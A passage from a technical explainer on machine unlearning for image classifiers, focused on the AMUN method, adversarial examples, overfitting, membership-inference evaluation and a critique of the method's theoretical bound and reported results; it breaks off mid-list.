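# Overfitting to Adversarial Examples in Machine Unlearning, and How Regularisation Limits It

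## Unlearning, adversarial examples and overfitting

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model after training. For example, if a patient withdraws consent, the operator of an image classifier trained on her scans has to produce a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on them. Most practical methods do this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected inputs. Some fine-tune on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen alteration that makes the model err. Such a method can fail through overfitting, because the model may memorise the altered inputs and still retain the influence of the data it was supposed to unlearn.

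### The retrained model as the standard

Much of the motivation for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), lists the regulation among the laws that create a need for unlearning. Deleting the data from a database does not remove whatever influence it had on the parameters (weights) of a model trained on it.

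Researchers divide the data as follows. The forget set holds the training examples whose influence has to go, and the retain set holds all the other training examples. The test set comes from the same source as both, but the model never saw it. A retrained model is one that starts from random weights and trains on the retain set only. Nothing in the forget set can have shaped it, and this is why the field treats it as the standard. Ren and colleagues write the task as a minimisation,

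p(unlearned) = arg min D(p, p\*),

where p\* is the output distribution of the retrained model, p ranges over the distributions that the unlearning method can reach, and D is some measure of distance between two distributions. The definition asks for two things at once: the model should reveal as little as possible about the forgotten data, and it should keep its other abilities, which the literature calls its utility.

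A model retrained without the forget set still classifies most of it correctly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and retrained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the rest. The retrained models classified 94.49% of the forget set and 94.33% of the test set correctly, against 100% of the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set stays high because the remaining pictures of ships, for example, are enough for a model to learn what a ship looks like. But confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its answer, is much higher on examples seen in training than on unseen ones. The goal of unlearning is therefore a model that treats forgotten examples like unseen ones, which includes classifying most of them correctly.

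*Machine Unlearning* (2019) presents retraining as the most straightforward way to get provable guarantees, but retraining for every deletion request takes too much compute. The paper proposes a scheme called SISA, which aims to reduce this computation. SISA splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each one independently, and combines the models' outputs, so a deletion affects only the model whose shard held the example. *ERASER* (2023) classes SISA as an exact method, meaning that its result matches retraining. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights until the model resembles a retrained one. They take much less compute, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that the versions with guarantees apply only to simple models such as linear regression. For large networks, the evidence that approximate unlearning worked is empirical, so its strength depends on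 the quality of the test.

### Making adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. They also gave the cheapest way to make one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

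Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss by the same small amount ε, the radius of the attack.

For example, suppose a logistic regression on three pixels has weights (2, −3, 1), where a positive score means class A and a negative score class B. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) belongs to class A, and its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, which gives a 62% probability of A. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in those directions gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The score is now 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.1, and the probability of A drops to 47.5%. The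 model therefore classifies the new input as B, and this incorrect class is the adversarial label.

With three pixels, the change is easy to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that for a linear model the shift in score is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so at a fixed ε it grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With weights as large as those above, a perturbation a hundred times smaller would still move the score by about 6. Their logistic regression model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, had 99% error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

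For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within its radius. For a deep network it is an approximation, since the gradient changes along the way, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was built for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

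xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack takes a step of size α, smaller than ε, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. After each step, the projection Π keeps the input within the permitted distance of the original. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. In the toy case with α = 0.04, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.26, then to 0.02. A third step would change each pixel by 0.12 in total, so the projection cuts the change to 0.1 and the score becomes −0.1, the same as with FGSM. In a deep network the two attacks generally end at different points, and PGD tends to find the higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and got final losses in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much higher losses.

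### Two uses of the same input

The usual reason to train on adversarial examples is defence. Adversarial training solves a problem with one optimisation nested inside another, which Mądry and colleagues state as

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part searches for weights that keep the loss under these perturbations low on average (E) over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two by attacking a batch of inputs, updating the weights on the attacked versions with their correct labels, and then attacking the next batch using the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% in this way. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending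 on the noise type, because random changes mostly cancel out.

Unlearning can use the same altered input with the opposite label. In the toy case, adversarial training would label (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) as class A and push the boundary between the classes away from the original. An unlearning method such as AMUN, proposed by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, labels it as class B, which the model already predicts. Training then raises the model's confidence in B at a point very close to the original, which still has label A. Fitting both labels tends to lower the model's confidence in A. A retrained model would also have lower confidence on the forgotten example. The adversarial set is the collection of such altered inputs for the whole forget set.

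Because of this difference in labels, results from one field are only limited evidence about the other. Researchers have measured many failures of adversarial training, but in models trained on correct labels, usually with new adversarial examples generated at every step. An unlearning run may instead generate its adversarial examples once and train on them repeatedly with wrong labels.

### Three kinds of overfitting

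A model overfits when it fits the particular examples in its training data at the expense of examples it has not seen. Typically, its training error keeps falling while its test error rises. Ordinary deep learning shows surprisingly little overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that practitioners routinely train large networks to zero training error without apparent harm to test accuracy. Adversarial examples change this in more than one way.

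The failure specific to unlearning is memorising the perturbations. The model fits the exact examples in the adversarial set without making the wider change they were meant to cause. In the toy case, a flexible network (but not a linear model) could learn to answer B with near certainty in a tiny region around (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) while staying as confident as ever on the original. The fine-tuning loss would be excellent, but the trace would remain. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say that overfitting to the adversarial example should be avoided through early stopping and a suitable learning rate. Detecting it requires testing the model on the forgotten originals, because the loss on the adversarial set does not reveal it.

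Robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues use the term for when the error on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images rises. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. The attack is the same in training and testing and only the images differ, so no check on the training set can reveal the problem.

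Catastrophic overfitting happens faster than robust overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Fast is better than free* to describe a collapse in networks trained against FGSM. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the data), a reasonably resistant model falls to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its own training images. One such network classified 85.18% of clean test images correctly but none under PGD at a radius of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel). It had adapted only to the one-step attack. Testing a single batch of training images with a stronger attack reveals the collapse immediately, and Rice and colleagues use this to distinguish it from robust overfitting. They also found robust overfitting in FGSM-trained networks that had avoided the collapse.

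Researchers disagree about why networks overfit to FGSM examples. Wong and colleagues suspect a lack of variety. When FGSM starts from the unaltered image, it changes each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or ε, so they think the network learns to resist only those values. Starting from a random point within the radius raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01%. Mądry and colleagues had earlier blamed the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start stops working at larger radii, and argues that it helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. The dispute matters here because the variety explanation would carry over most naturally to unlearning with a small, fixed adversarial set.

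### Wanted and unwanted forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting in unlearning is the loss of a model's general ability along with the information it was supposed to forget. It is unrelated to catastrophic overfitting. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, can cause catastrophic forgetting because it reverses the sign of the training loss on the forget set, so that each update makes the correct answers less likely. That loss has no upper limit, and the objective doesn't stop the updates once the model resembles a retrained one. Ren and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set, with a coefficient that sets its strength.

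Assigning random wrong labels to the original forget images carries a similar risk. Those images come from the same distribution as the rest of the training data, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that a model cannot be made to misclassify part of that distribution while staying accurate on the rest. They argue that adversarial examples paired with their adversarial labels avoid this conflict because the model already predicts those labels.

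### Measuring what remains

A membership inference attack guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. It exploits the gap in the model's confidence between seen and unseen examples. Researchers run it on the forget set to check for any remaining trace of those examples. Attack scores can measure different things. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) separates the rate at which an attack correctly classifies forgotten examples as outside the training set from the leakage about retained examples, which tends to be greatest in the retrained model. Simple attacks can also be too weak to detect a trace. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports an attack that did little better than guessing, and whose score jumped to 0 or 1 after the experimenters added or removed a few samples. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore add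 a stronger attack, RMIA, for which they trained 128 extra models. Each example was in the training data of half of these models.

The forget-test AUC (area under the curve) summarises such an attack's performance in one number. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms, and the area under it equals the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen forgotten example a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and retrained models score 50.00% on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data forgotten. The same attack reached only 64.17% when used to distinguish the retrained model's training examples from unseen ones, so a forget-test AUC of 60% after unlearning means that most of the detectable trace remains.

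The average gap is the mean absolute difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one on four values: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and a membership score, which may be the forget-test AUC or the score of an older attack. Lower is better. In the experiments of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on the retain set differed from retraining by 0.67, 3.36, 2.12 and 2.08 percentage points, an average gap of 2.06. Gradient ascent without access to the retain set shows why the measure needs to include the accuracies. Its forget-test AUC was almost perfect at 49.78%, but its accuracy had fallen to about 5% on all three sets, and its average gap was 68.53.

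## How fine-tuning on adversarial examples removes a trace, and how memorising them prevents it

Adversarial Machine UNlearning (AMUN) briefly fine-tunes a model on the forget set and one adversarial copy of each forget image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model comes close to a retrained model on all four values of the average gap. However, the same training can fail to remove the trace if the model memorises the adversarial copies.

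### Building the adversarial set

For each forget image, the search starts with a small radius ε and runs PGD within it. If the model still classifies the altered image correctly, the search doubles ε and runs PGD again. Once the model misclassifies the altered image, the search stops and adds it to the adversarial set, labelled with the class the model predicted. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use 50 PGD steps at each radius, with a step size of ε/10. They use Euclidean distance, so ε limits the total change to the image rather than setting a separate limit for each pixel.

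The adversarial copies are meant to be as close as possible to the originals, so that fine-tuning moves the boundary between classes only around the forget images. A post from the research group behind the method, Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Adversarial Machine UNlearning (AMUN)*, describes the search as finding the closest adversarial example, but the search doubles the radius after each failed attempt, so it can overshoot. Suppose it starts at a radius of 0.1, and PGD needs at least 0.45 to change the class. The search fails at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and succeeds at 0.8. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within the radius, so the copy may end up 0.8 away, almost twice as far as necessary. A few more runs between 0.4 and 0.8 would bring it closer, but the algorithm doesn't include them.

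When the retain set is available, fine-tuning uses the retain set, the forget set with its correct labels, and the adversarial set. If the forget set is a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, this comes to 45,000 retained images, 5,000 forget images and 5,000 adversarial copies. The forget images are included because a model that trains on the copies alone can start to misclassify the originals, which a retrained model mostly gets right. With very large forget sets, though, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues noticed some improvement when they left the originals out.

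The wrong labels do little harm to the model in general. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on all of the training data plus the adversarial set, and its test accuracy stayed similar to that of a model fine-tuned on the training data alone. (They also tried other labels and other altered images, which did worse.)

AMUN saves less computation as the forget set grows. Retraining on 45,000 images for 200 epochs took 9 million passes of an image through the network. AMUN's ten epochs on 55,000 inputs take 550,000 passes, and PGD takes another 250,000 for each radius tried on all the forget images. If the search needs three radii per image, the total is 1.3 million passes, about a seventh as many as retraining. With half of the data forgotten, the same assumption gives 4.5 million passes for AMUN and 5 million for retraining, a saving of about a tenth. These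 are rough counts, and they leave out the search for a good learning rate.

### Results with the retain set

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, drew three random forget sets of each size, and ran every method three times on each combination of model and forget set, giving 27 runs per method and set size. They chose the learning rate by a grid search on a separate random subset. The table compares AMUN with retraining and with SalUn, the earlier method with the lowest reported gaps. SalUn trains on random wrong labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. The gap is in percentage points, and all other values are percentages.

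| Share forgotten | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC | Reported average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 94.49 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 0 |
| 10% | AMUN | 95.45 | 99.57 | 93.45 | 50.18 | 0.62 |
| 10% | SalUn | 96.25 | 98.14 | 93.06 | 50.88 | 1.44 |
| 50% | Retrained | 92.09 | 100.00 | 91.85 | 50.01 | 0 |
| 50% | AMUN | 93.50 | 99.71 | 92.39 | 49.99 | 0.33 |
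| 50% | SalUn | 96.68 | 99.89 | 91.97 | 50.86 | 1.36 |

With a tenth of the data forgotten, AMUN's four differences from retraining are 0.96, 0.43, 0.88 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.61, which matches the reported gap of 0.62 apart from rounding. With half forgotten, the differences are 1.41, 0.29, 0.54 and 0.02. These average 0.57, well above the reported 0.33. Calculating the gap for each run and then averaging cannot explain the lower figure, because a mean of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the means. Some other reported gaps for the larger forget set are also too low. For example, gradient ascent's is reported as 4.62 but should be 6.02.

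The accuracies are probably right, because they reproduce the reported value of 1.37 in another version of the average gap, where the researchers replace the AUC with the score of an older membership attack. AMUN also keeps its lead after the correction. With the AUC as the fourth value, its recomputed gap is 0.57, against 1.37 for the best earlier method, fine-tuning with random wrong labels. But AMUN looks worse on the larger forget set under the older attack, which scored 13.53 after AMUN and 16.78 after retraining.

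The conference version, *Not All Wrong is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025), has a new title but the same abstract as the preprint. The paper's conference slides show the same algorithm and results, including the 0.33. The first author's dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), repeats that figure.

After AMUN has removed a tenth of the data, the strong attack, RMIA, gets an AUC of 50.18%, with a reported spread of 0.36. All these versions fairly describe that as no better than guessing. The accuracies still show a small trace, though. The unlearned models classified 95.45% of the forget set correctly but only 93.45% of the test set, a difference of 2.00 points, compared with 0.16 for the retrained models. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct would get an AUC of 51.0%, slightly more than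 RMIA got. This attack is very weak and reveals little about any single image, but it shows that an AUC near 50% from one attack doesn't rule out a trace that another can find.

### Why two labels lower the model's confidence

In an example with invented numbers, a model has two classes, A and B. The original x belongs to A, and its copy x′ has the adversarial label B. Before fine-tuning, the model gives x a 99.9% probability of A and x′ a 55% probability of B. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training label. Its gradient pushes on the log-odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), with a strength of one minus that probability. So x pushes towards A with a strength of only 0.001, while x′ pushes towards B with a strength of 0.45.

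The two images are almost identical, so a change in the weights that makes B more likely for x′ tends to make it more likely for x as well, which lowers the model's confidence in A on x. As that confidence falls, the gradient from x towards A grows, and it balances the gradient from x′ towards B when the model is equally confident in both labels. How far the confidence has fallen by then depends on how steeply the model's output can change between the two images.

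Let K be the most that the log-odds can change per unit of distance, and d the distance from x to x′. To fit both labels with margin m, the model needs log-odds of at least m at x and at most −m at x′. The log-odds then have to change by at least 2m over the distance d, so

2m ≤ K · d, and therefore m ≤ K · d / 2.

A margin of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for each label. The table gives the highest confidence the model can have in both labels at once, and the remaining loss on each.

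| K | d | Largest margin | Confidence in each label | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 99% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 99% | 0.007 |

At d = 0.1 and K = 10, the model cannot have high confidence in B on the copy without losing most of its confidence in A on the original. At d = 1, it can memorise the copy and keep about 99% confidence in A on the original, so the fine-tuning loss is almost zero although the trace is intact. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues got weaker results with a faster attack that finds more distant copies, and they similarly attribute this to the model being able to fit both inputs without changing much.

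The last row of the table shows that even a nearby copy does not guarantee that the trace is removed, because fine-tuning can raise K. A network that becomes ten times steeper in the small region between x and x′ can memorise a copy at distance 0.1 as easily as a less steep network memorises one at distance 1. The number of passes over the copies, the learning rate and limits on the weights could therefore all affect the outcome, even when the adversarial set stays the same.

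Trained networks are also often already steep near their training images. In the example, going from 99.9% A to 55% B changes the log-odds by 7.1 over a distance of 0.1, which requires a K of at least 71. If fine-tuning cannot make the model any steeper, the best balance is a margin of 3.55, or 97% confidence, for each label. The log-odds for the original would fall by about half, but its probability would fall by less than three percentage points.

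A modest loss of confidence may be what unlearning needs, because retrained models are still fairly sure of most images they have never seen. An original image classified with only 62% confidence would often stand out as unusually uncertain, so forgetting too much can be as detectable as forgetting too little. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plotted the log-odds of the correct class before and after unlearning with AMUN. Before unlearning, the values for the forget set had the same distribution as those for the retain set. Afterwards, they had moved towards the distribution for the test set, as the mechanism predicts.

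The model can also forget too much while its loss on the copies is low. Suppose Kd is 1 and the model reaches 95% confidence in B on the copy. Its log-odds for A are then −2.9 on the copy and at most −1.9 on the original, so it gives A a probability of at most 13% on the original. The copy's loss is as low as when the model memorises the copy, but here the model now misclassifies the original.

A good match with a retrained model on the original sample does not guarantee a match on nearby inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out that guarantees for approximate unlearning typically cover only the original forget samples, and that an unlearned and a retrained model can disagree after a tiny change to the input. This is particularly worth checking with AMUN because it trains the model to predict B at x′, where a retrained model may well predict A.

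### The bound on the distance to a retrained model

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the weights. It covers one forgotten example x with class A and its copy x′ with class B, at distance d from x. The original, retrained and unlearned models have weights θₒ, θᵣ and θᵤ, and losses ℓₒ, ℓᵣ and ℓᵤ. For instance, ℓᵤ(x′, B) is the unlearned model's loss on the copy with its adversarial label. R(θ) is the sum of the losses over the whole training set plus the copy.

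The theorem assumes that R is convex in the weights, so that it has no local minima other than global ones, and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the weights. It assumes that the model is L-Lipschitz in its input. (L is a Lipschitz constant here, not the loss as in the attack formulas.) The original and retrained models have near-zero loss on their own training data. Unlearning consists of a single gradient step on R with learning rate 1/β. Then

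‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵣ‖² + (2/β)(L·d − C),

where C = ℓₒ(x′, A) + ℓᵤ(x′, B) − ℓᵣ(x, A) − ℓᵣ(x′, B).

The left side is the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. A larger C makes the bound smaller, and the researchers connect each part of C to a practical factor:

- ℓₒ(x′, A) is large when the attack is strong.
- ℓᵤ(x′, B) stays high when fine-tuning does not overfit to the adversarial example, which is the basis of their advice to stop early.
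- ℓᵣ(x, A) is low when the retrained model generalises well to the forgotten example.
- ℓᵣ(x′, B) is low when the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also fools the retrained model.

The proof starts from the gradient step. With g for the gradient of R at θₒ, the step gives θᵤ = θₒ − g/β, and expanding the square gives

‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖² = ‖θₒ − θᵣ‖² − (2/β)⟨g, θₒ − θᵣ⟩ + (1/β²)‖g‖².

The angle brackets are an inner product. Convexity limits the middle term, since −⟨g, θₒ − θᵣ⟩ ≤ R(θᵣ) − R(θₒ). Smoothness limits the last term, because a step of this size must lower R by at least ‖g‖²/(2β), and so ‖g‖² ≤ 2β(R(θₒ) − R(θᵤ)). When the two limits are put together, R(θₒ) cancels:

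‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵣ‖² + (2/β)(R(θᵣ) − R(θᵤ)).

The overfitting term enters at this point. The losses on the retain set are near zero by assumption, which leaves only the losses on x and x′:

R(θᵣ) − R(θᵤ) = ℓᵣ(x, A) + ℓᵣ(x′, B) − ℓᵤ(x, A) − ℓᵤ(x′, B).

The bound subtracts the unlearned model's loss on the copy and its loss on the forgotten original, ℓᵤ(x, A), so a very low value of either makes the bound larger.

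The final step removes ℓᵤ(x, A). By convexity, ℓᵤ(x, A) is at least ℓₒ(x, A), because the gradient of ℓₒ(x, A) is zero when ℓₒ(x, A) is zero. Under the Lipschitz assumption, the original model's loss differs by at most L·d between x and x′. This requires the loss, not just the model's output, to be L-Lipschitz in the input. Adding and subtracting ℓₒ(x′, A) then gives −ℓᵤ(x, A) ≤ L·d − ℓₒ(x′, A), which supplies the remaining terms of the theorem.

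### What the bound supports

The terms for distance and attack strength turn out to be slack that this last step adds. The following derivation is not in the preprint, but it uses only the theorem's own assumptions. A loss cannot be negative, so −ℓᵤ(x, A) ≤ 0. The original model has near-zero loss on x, so the Lipschitz assumption gives ℓₒ(x′, A) ≤ L·d. It follows that L·d − ℓₒ(x′, A) is never negative, apart from the small loss that the assumption neglects, and replacing it with zero gives a bound that is at least as tight:

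‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵣ‖² + (2/β)(ℓᵣ(x, A) + ℓᵣ(x′, B) − ℓᵤ(x′, B)).

The shorter bound drops distance and attack strength but keeps the overfitting term. For the earlier pair, L = 71 and d = 0.1, so L·d = 7.1, and ℓₒ(x′, A) = 0.8. Suppose ℓᵣ(x, A) = 0.2, ℓᵣ(x′, B) = 0.9 and ℓᵤ(x′, B) = 0.3. The bracket is then 7.1 in the published bound and 0.8 in the shorter one. If the unlearned model's loss on the copy falls from 0.3 to 0.05, both brackets grow by 0.25.

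The theorem therefore gives weak support for choosing close copies or strong attacks. In the published bound, L·d can't approach zero. The original model misclassifies x′, so it gives A a probability of at most one half, and L·d is at least log 2, about 0.69. Distance might still matter through transfer, but not necessarily in favour of close copies. The retrained model will often label a copy very close to x as A, just as it labels x, and this raises ℓᵣ(x′, B). The case for close copies has to come from experiments and from the Kd/2 argument, where distance limits what the model can fit.

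The overfitting term is sounder, but the proof drops ℓᵤ(x, A), the loss on the forgotten original, which is the only quantity that distinguishes a memorised copy from real forgetting. Keeping it would tighten the bound further. A larger upper bound also means only that the theorem guarantees less; the weights may be no further apart.

The theorem also does not guarantee that unlearning brings the model closer to a retrained one unless R(θᵣ) is below R(θᵤ). A gradient step of this size cannot raise R, so R(θᵤ) is at most R(θₒ), which is about 0.60 in the example (the original model's loss on the copy with label B). The retrained model would therefore need a combined loss below 0.60 on x and x′. If its loss on x is 0.2, it has to give B more than 67% on the copy, whereas the original model, which the attack targeted, gave it only 55%. Some adversarial examples may transfer that well, but the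 condition is demanding.

The assumptions also do not fit deep networks, which can memorise the perturbations but have a loss that is not convex in the weights. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but it is a linear model and cannot memorise them. AMUN runs for ten epochs, which is about 4,300 updates at a common batch size of 128, rather than the one assumed. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how deep networks behave, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. In the conference slides, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call the distance a proxy for the difference from the retrained model.

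The single step matters most for early stopping. With only one step at a fixed learning rate, training can't be stopped early, and the operator can't set the loss on the copy afterwards. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation states the same bound and mentions early stopping under the term C, but omits it from the list of five conditions that make the method more effective. The slides and the lab's post do list preventing overfitting among the factors that follow from the theory.

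The first half of the proof holds from any starting weights, so under convexity it can be extended to many steps, which again goes beyond the preprint. Each further full-gradient step to weights θₜ adds at most (2/β)(R(θᵣ) − R(θₜ)) to the squared distance. The bound shrinks while R(θₜ) is above R(θᵣ) and grows once it is below, so by this reasoning fine-tuning should stop when its loss on the mixture reaches the loss a retrained model would have on the same data. An operator without a retrained model does not know that loss. In the example, the retrained model's loss is 1.1 and fine-tuning starts at 0.60, so the bound grows from the first step and is smallest with no fine-tuning.

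## Choosing the adversarial examples

Building an adversarial set involves four choices: the attack, the distance between copy and original, the model to attack, and the label. AMUN runs PGD on the model that is about to unlearn, keeps the first copy that changes the predicted class, and labels it with the new class. A strong attack finds close copies, which are hard for the model to fit without losing confidence in the original. Training on a label that the model already predicts should do little harm. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested alternatives to all four choices, but changed the attack and the distance together.

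### A weaker attack and more distant copies

The weaker attack is a variant of FGSM. It computes the sign of the gradient once and moves the image in that direction until the predicted class changes. If a few steps are not enough, it adds a small random perturbation to the image and starts again. This is much faster than PGD. The researchers tuned the fine-tuning settings separately for the new adversarial set, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the results.

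The table compares the two attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, along with PGD copies made on a different model. Retrained models had a test accuracy of 94.33% when a tenth of the data was forgotten and 91.85% when half was forgotten. The gap is in percentage points. The reported 0.33 should be 0.57.

| Retain set used | Share forgotten | Adversarial set | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC | Reported average gap |
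|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | PGD | 93.45 | 50.18 | 0.62 |
| Yes | 10% | FGSM variant | 93.87 | 50.64 | 0.92 |
| Yes | 10% | PGD on another model | 92.64 | 48.70 | 1.57 |
| Yes | 50% | PGD | 92.39 | 49.99 | 0.33 |
| Yes | 50% | FGSM variant | 89.41 | 50.93 | 1.81 |
| Yes | 50% | PGD on another model | 91.49 | 47.36 | 1.15 |
| No | 10% | PGD | 91.67 | 52.24 | 1.94 |
| No | 10% | FGSM variant | 92.14 | 56.58 | 3.46 |
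| No | 10% | PGD on another model | 90.56 | 48.29 | 3.07 |
| No | 50% | PGD | 89.43 | 52.60 | 2.51 |
| No | 50% | FGSM variant | 90.12 | 54.54 | 3.29 |
| No | 50% | PGD on another model | 83.61 | 51.11 | 6.70 |

The choice of attack affects the remaining trace most when fine-tuning has no access to the retain set. With a tenth of the data forgotten, PGD gives a forget-test AUC of 52.24% and an average gap of 1.94, while the FGSM variant gives 56.58% and 3.46. The reported spreads in the AUC are 0.23 and 1.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An AUC of 64.17% would mean that the whole detectable trace remained, so the FGSM variant leaves almost half of it and PGD about a sixth. Test accuracy is slightly higher with the FGSM variant, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model less overall.

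Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute this to distance, since the FGSM variant found the closer copy for fewer than 4% of the images. As in the Kd/2 example, the model can fit both a distant copy and the original without changing much. They also report that AMUN works better with these distant copies when fine-tuning excludes the originals, although they give no separate figures.

This is the most direct sign so far that memorised perturbations can leave a trace after unlearning. It is still indirect, because the comparison does not include the model's loss on the copies, which would show whether the model had memorised them or failed to learn them. Failing to learn them could also leave the trace in place.

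The comparison also does not separate the effect of attack strength from the effect of distance. Some of the extra distance arises because an FGSM step changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that barely affect the answer. If a tenth of a linear model's input pixels carry nearly all of the gradient in equal shares, moving along the sign of the gradient takes about √10, or 3.2, times the Euclidean distance needed along the gradient itself. The rest of the extra distance may come from computing the gradient only once. The conference slides list closer copies and higher-quality copies as separate factors that improve unlearning. One way to test them separately would be to keep PGD and increase only the radius.

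With the retain set, the choice of attack changes the AUC by less than one point. When half of the data is forgotten, the FGSM variant still does badly because its test accuracy drops to 89.41%. Its gap of 1.81 is larger than the 1.38 reported for fine-tuning with random wrong labels, so the paper's claim that the weaker attack still outperforms earlier methods does not hold in this setting.

### Copies made on another model

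Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, so an operator with several similar models could save computation by reusing one set of examples. To test this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 models separately on CIFAR-10, then applied unlearning to each model using adversarial examples made on the others.

These copies caused a different problem by pushing the forget-test AUC below 50% in three of the four settings, so the forgotten images looked less like training data than unseen images did. An attacker who knows this can reverse their guesses, which makes an AUC of 47.36% as useful to the attacker as one of 52.64%.

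Test accuracy was lower with transferred copies than with the model's own copies in every setting, and it fell to 83.61% without the retain set and with half of the data forgotten. A likely reason is that some transferred copies do not fool the model that has to unlearn. In the earlier two-class example, the model gave its own copy a 55% probability of B, so the label B pushed on the log-odds with a strength of 0.45. If the model gives a transferred copy only a 10% probability of B, the strength is 0.9. Fine-tuning on many such labels forces larger changes to the model.

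The paper says that transferred copies outperform all earlier methods when the retain set is unavailable. This is true with a tenth of the data forgotten, where their average gap is 3.07, compared with 4.11 for the best earlier method. It is not true with half forgotten, where their gap is 6.70 and the four earlier methods have reported gaps of 4.29 to 5.13 (5.5 to 5.8 when recomputed from their accuracies and AUCs). But those four methods had hardly removed anything, since the model still classified 100% of the forget set correctly, with AUCs of 62% to 63%. The average gap can therefore favour a method that leaves the trace over one that removes it but lowers accuracy.

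The theorem about AMUN involves a different kind of transfer, from the original model to the retrained one. According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, this transfer and the model's Lipschitz constant are the two factors that govern how well AMUN works. The experiment with transferred copies does not measure this kind of transfer, since all three source models had trained on the forget set.

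### Changing the label or the perturbation

Another set of experiments tested whether the adversarial copy and its label have to go together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the adversarial set with four alternatives:

- the original image with the adversarial label
- the original image with a different wrong label
- the adversarial copy with a different wrong label
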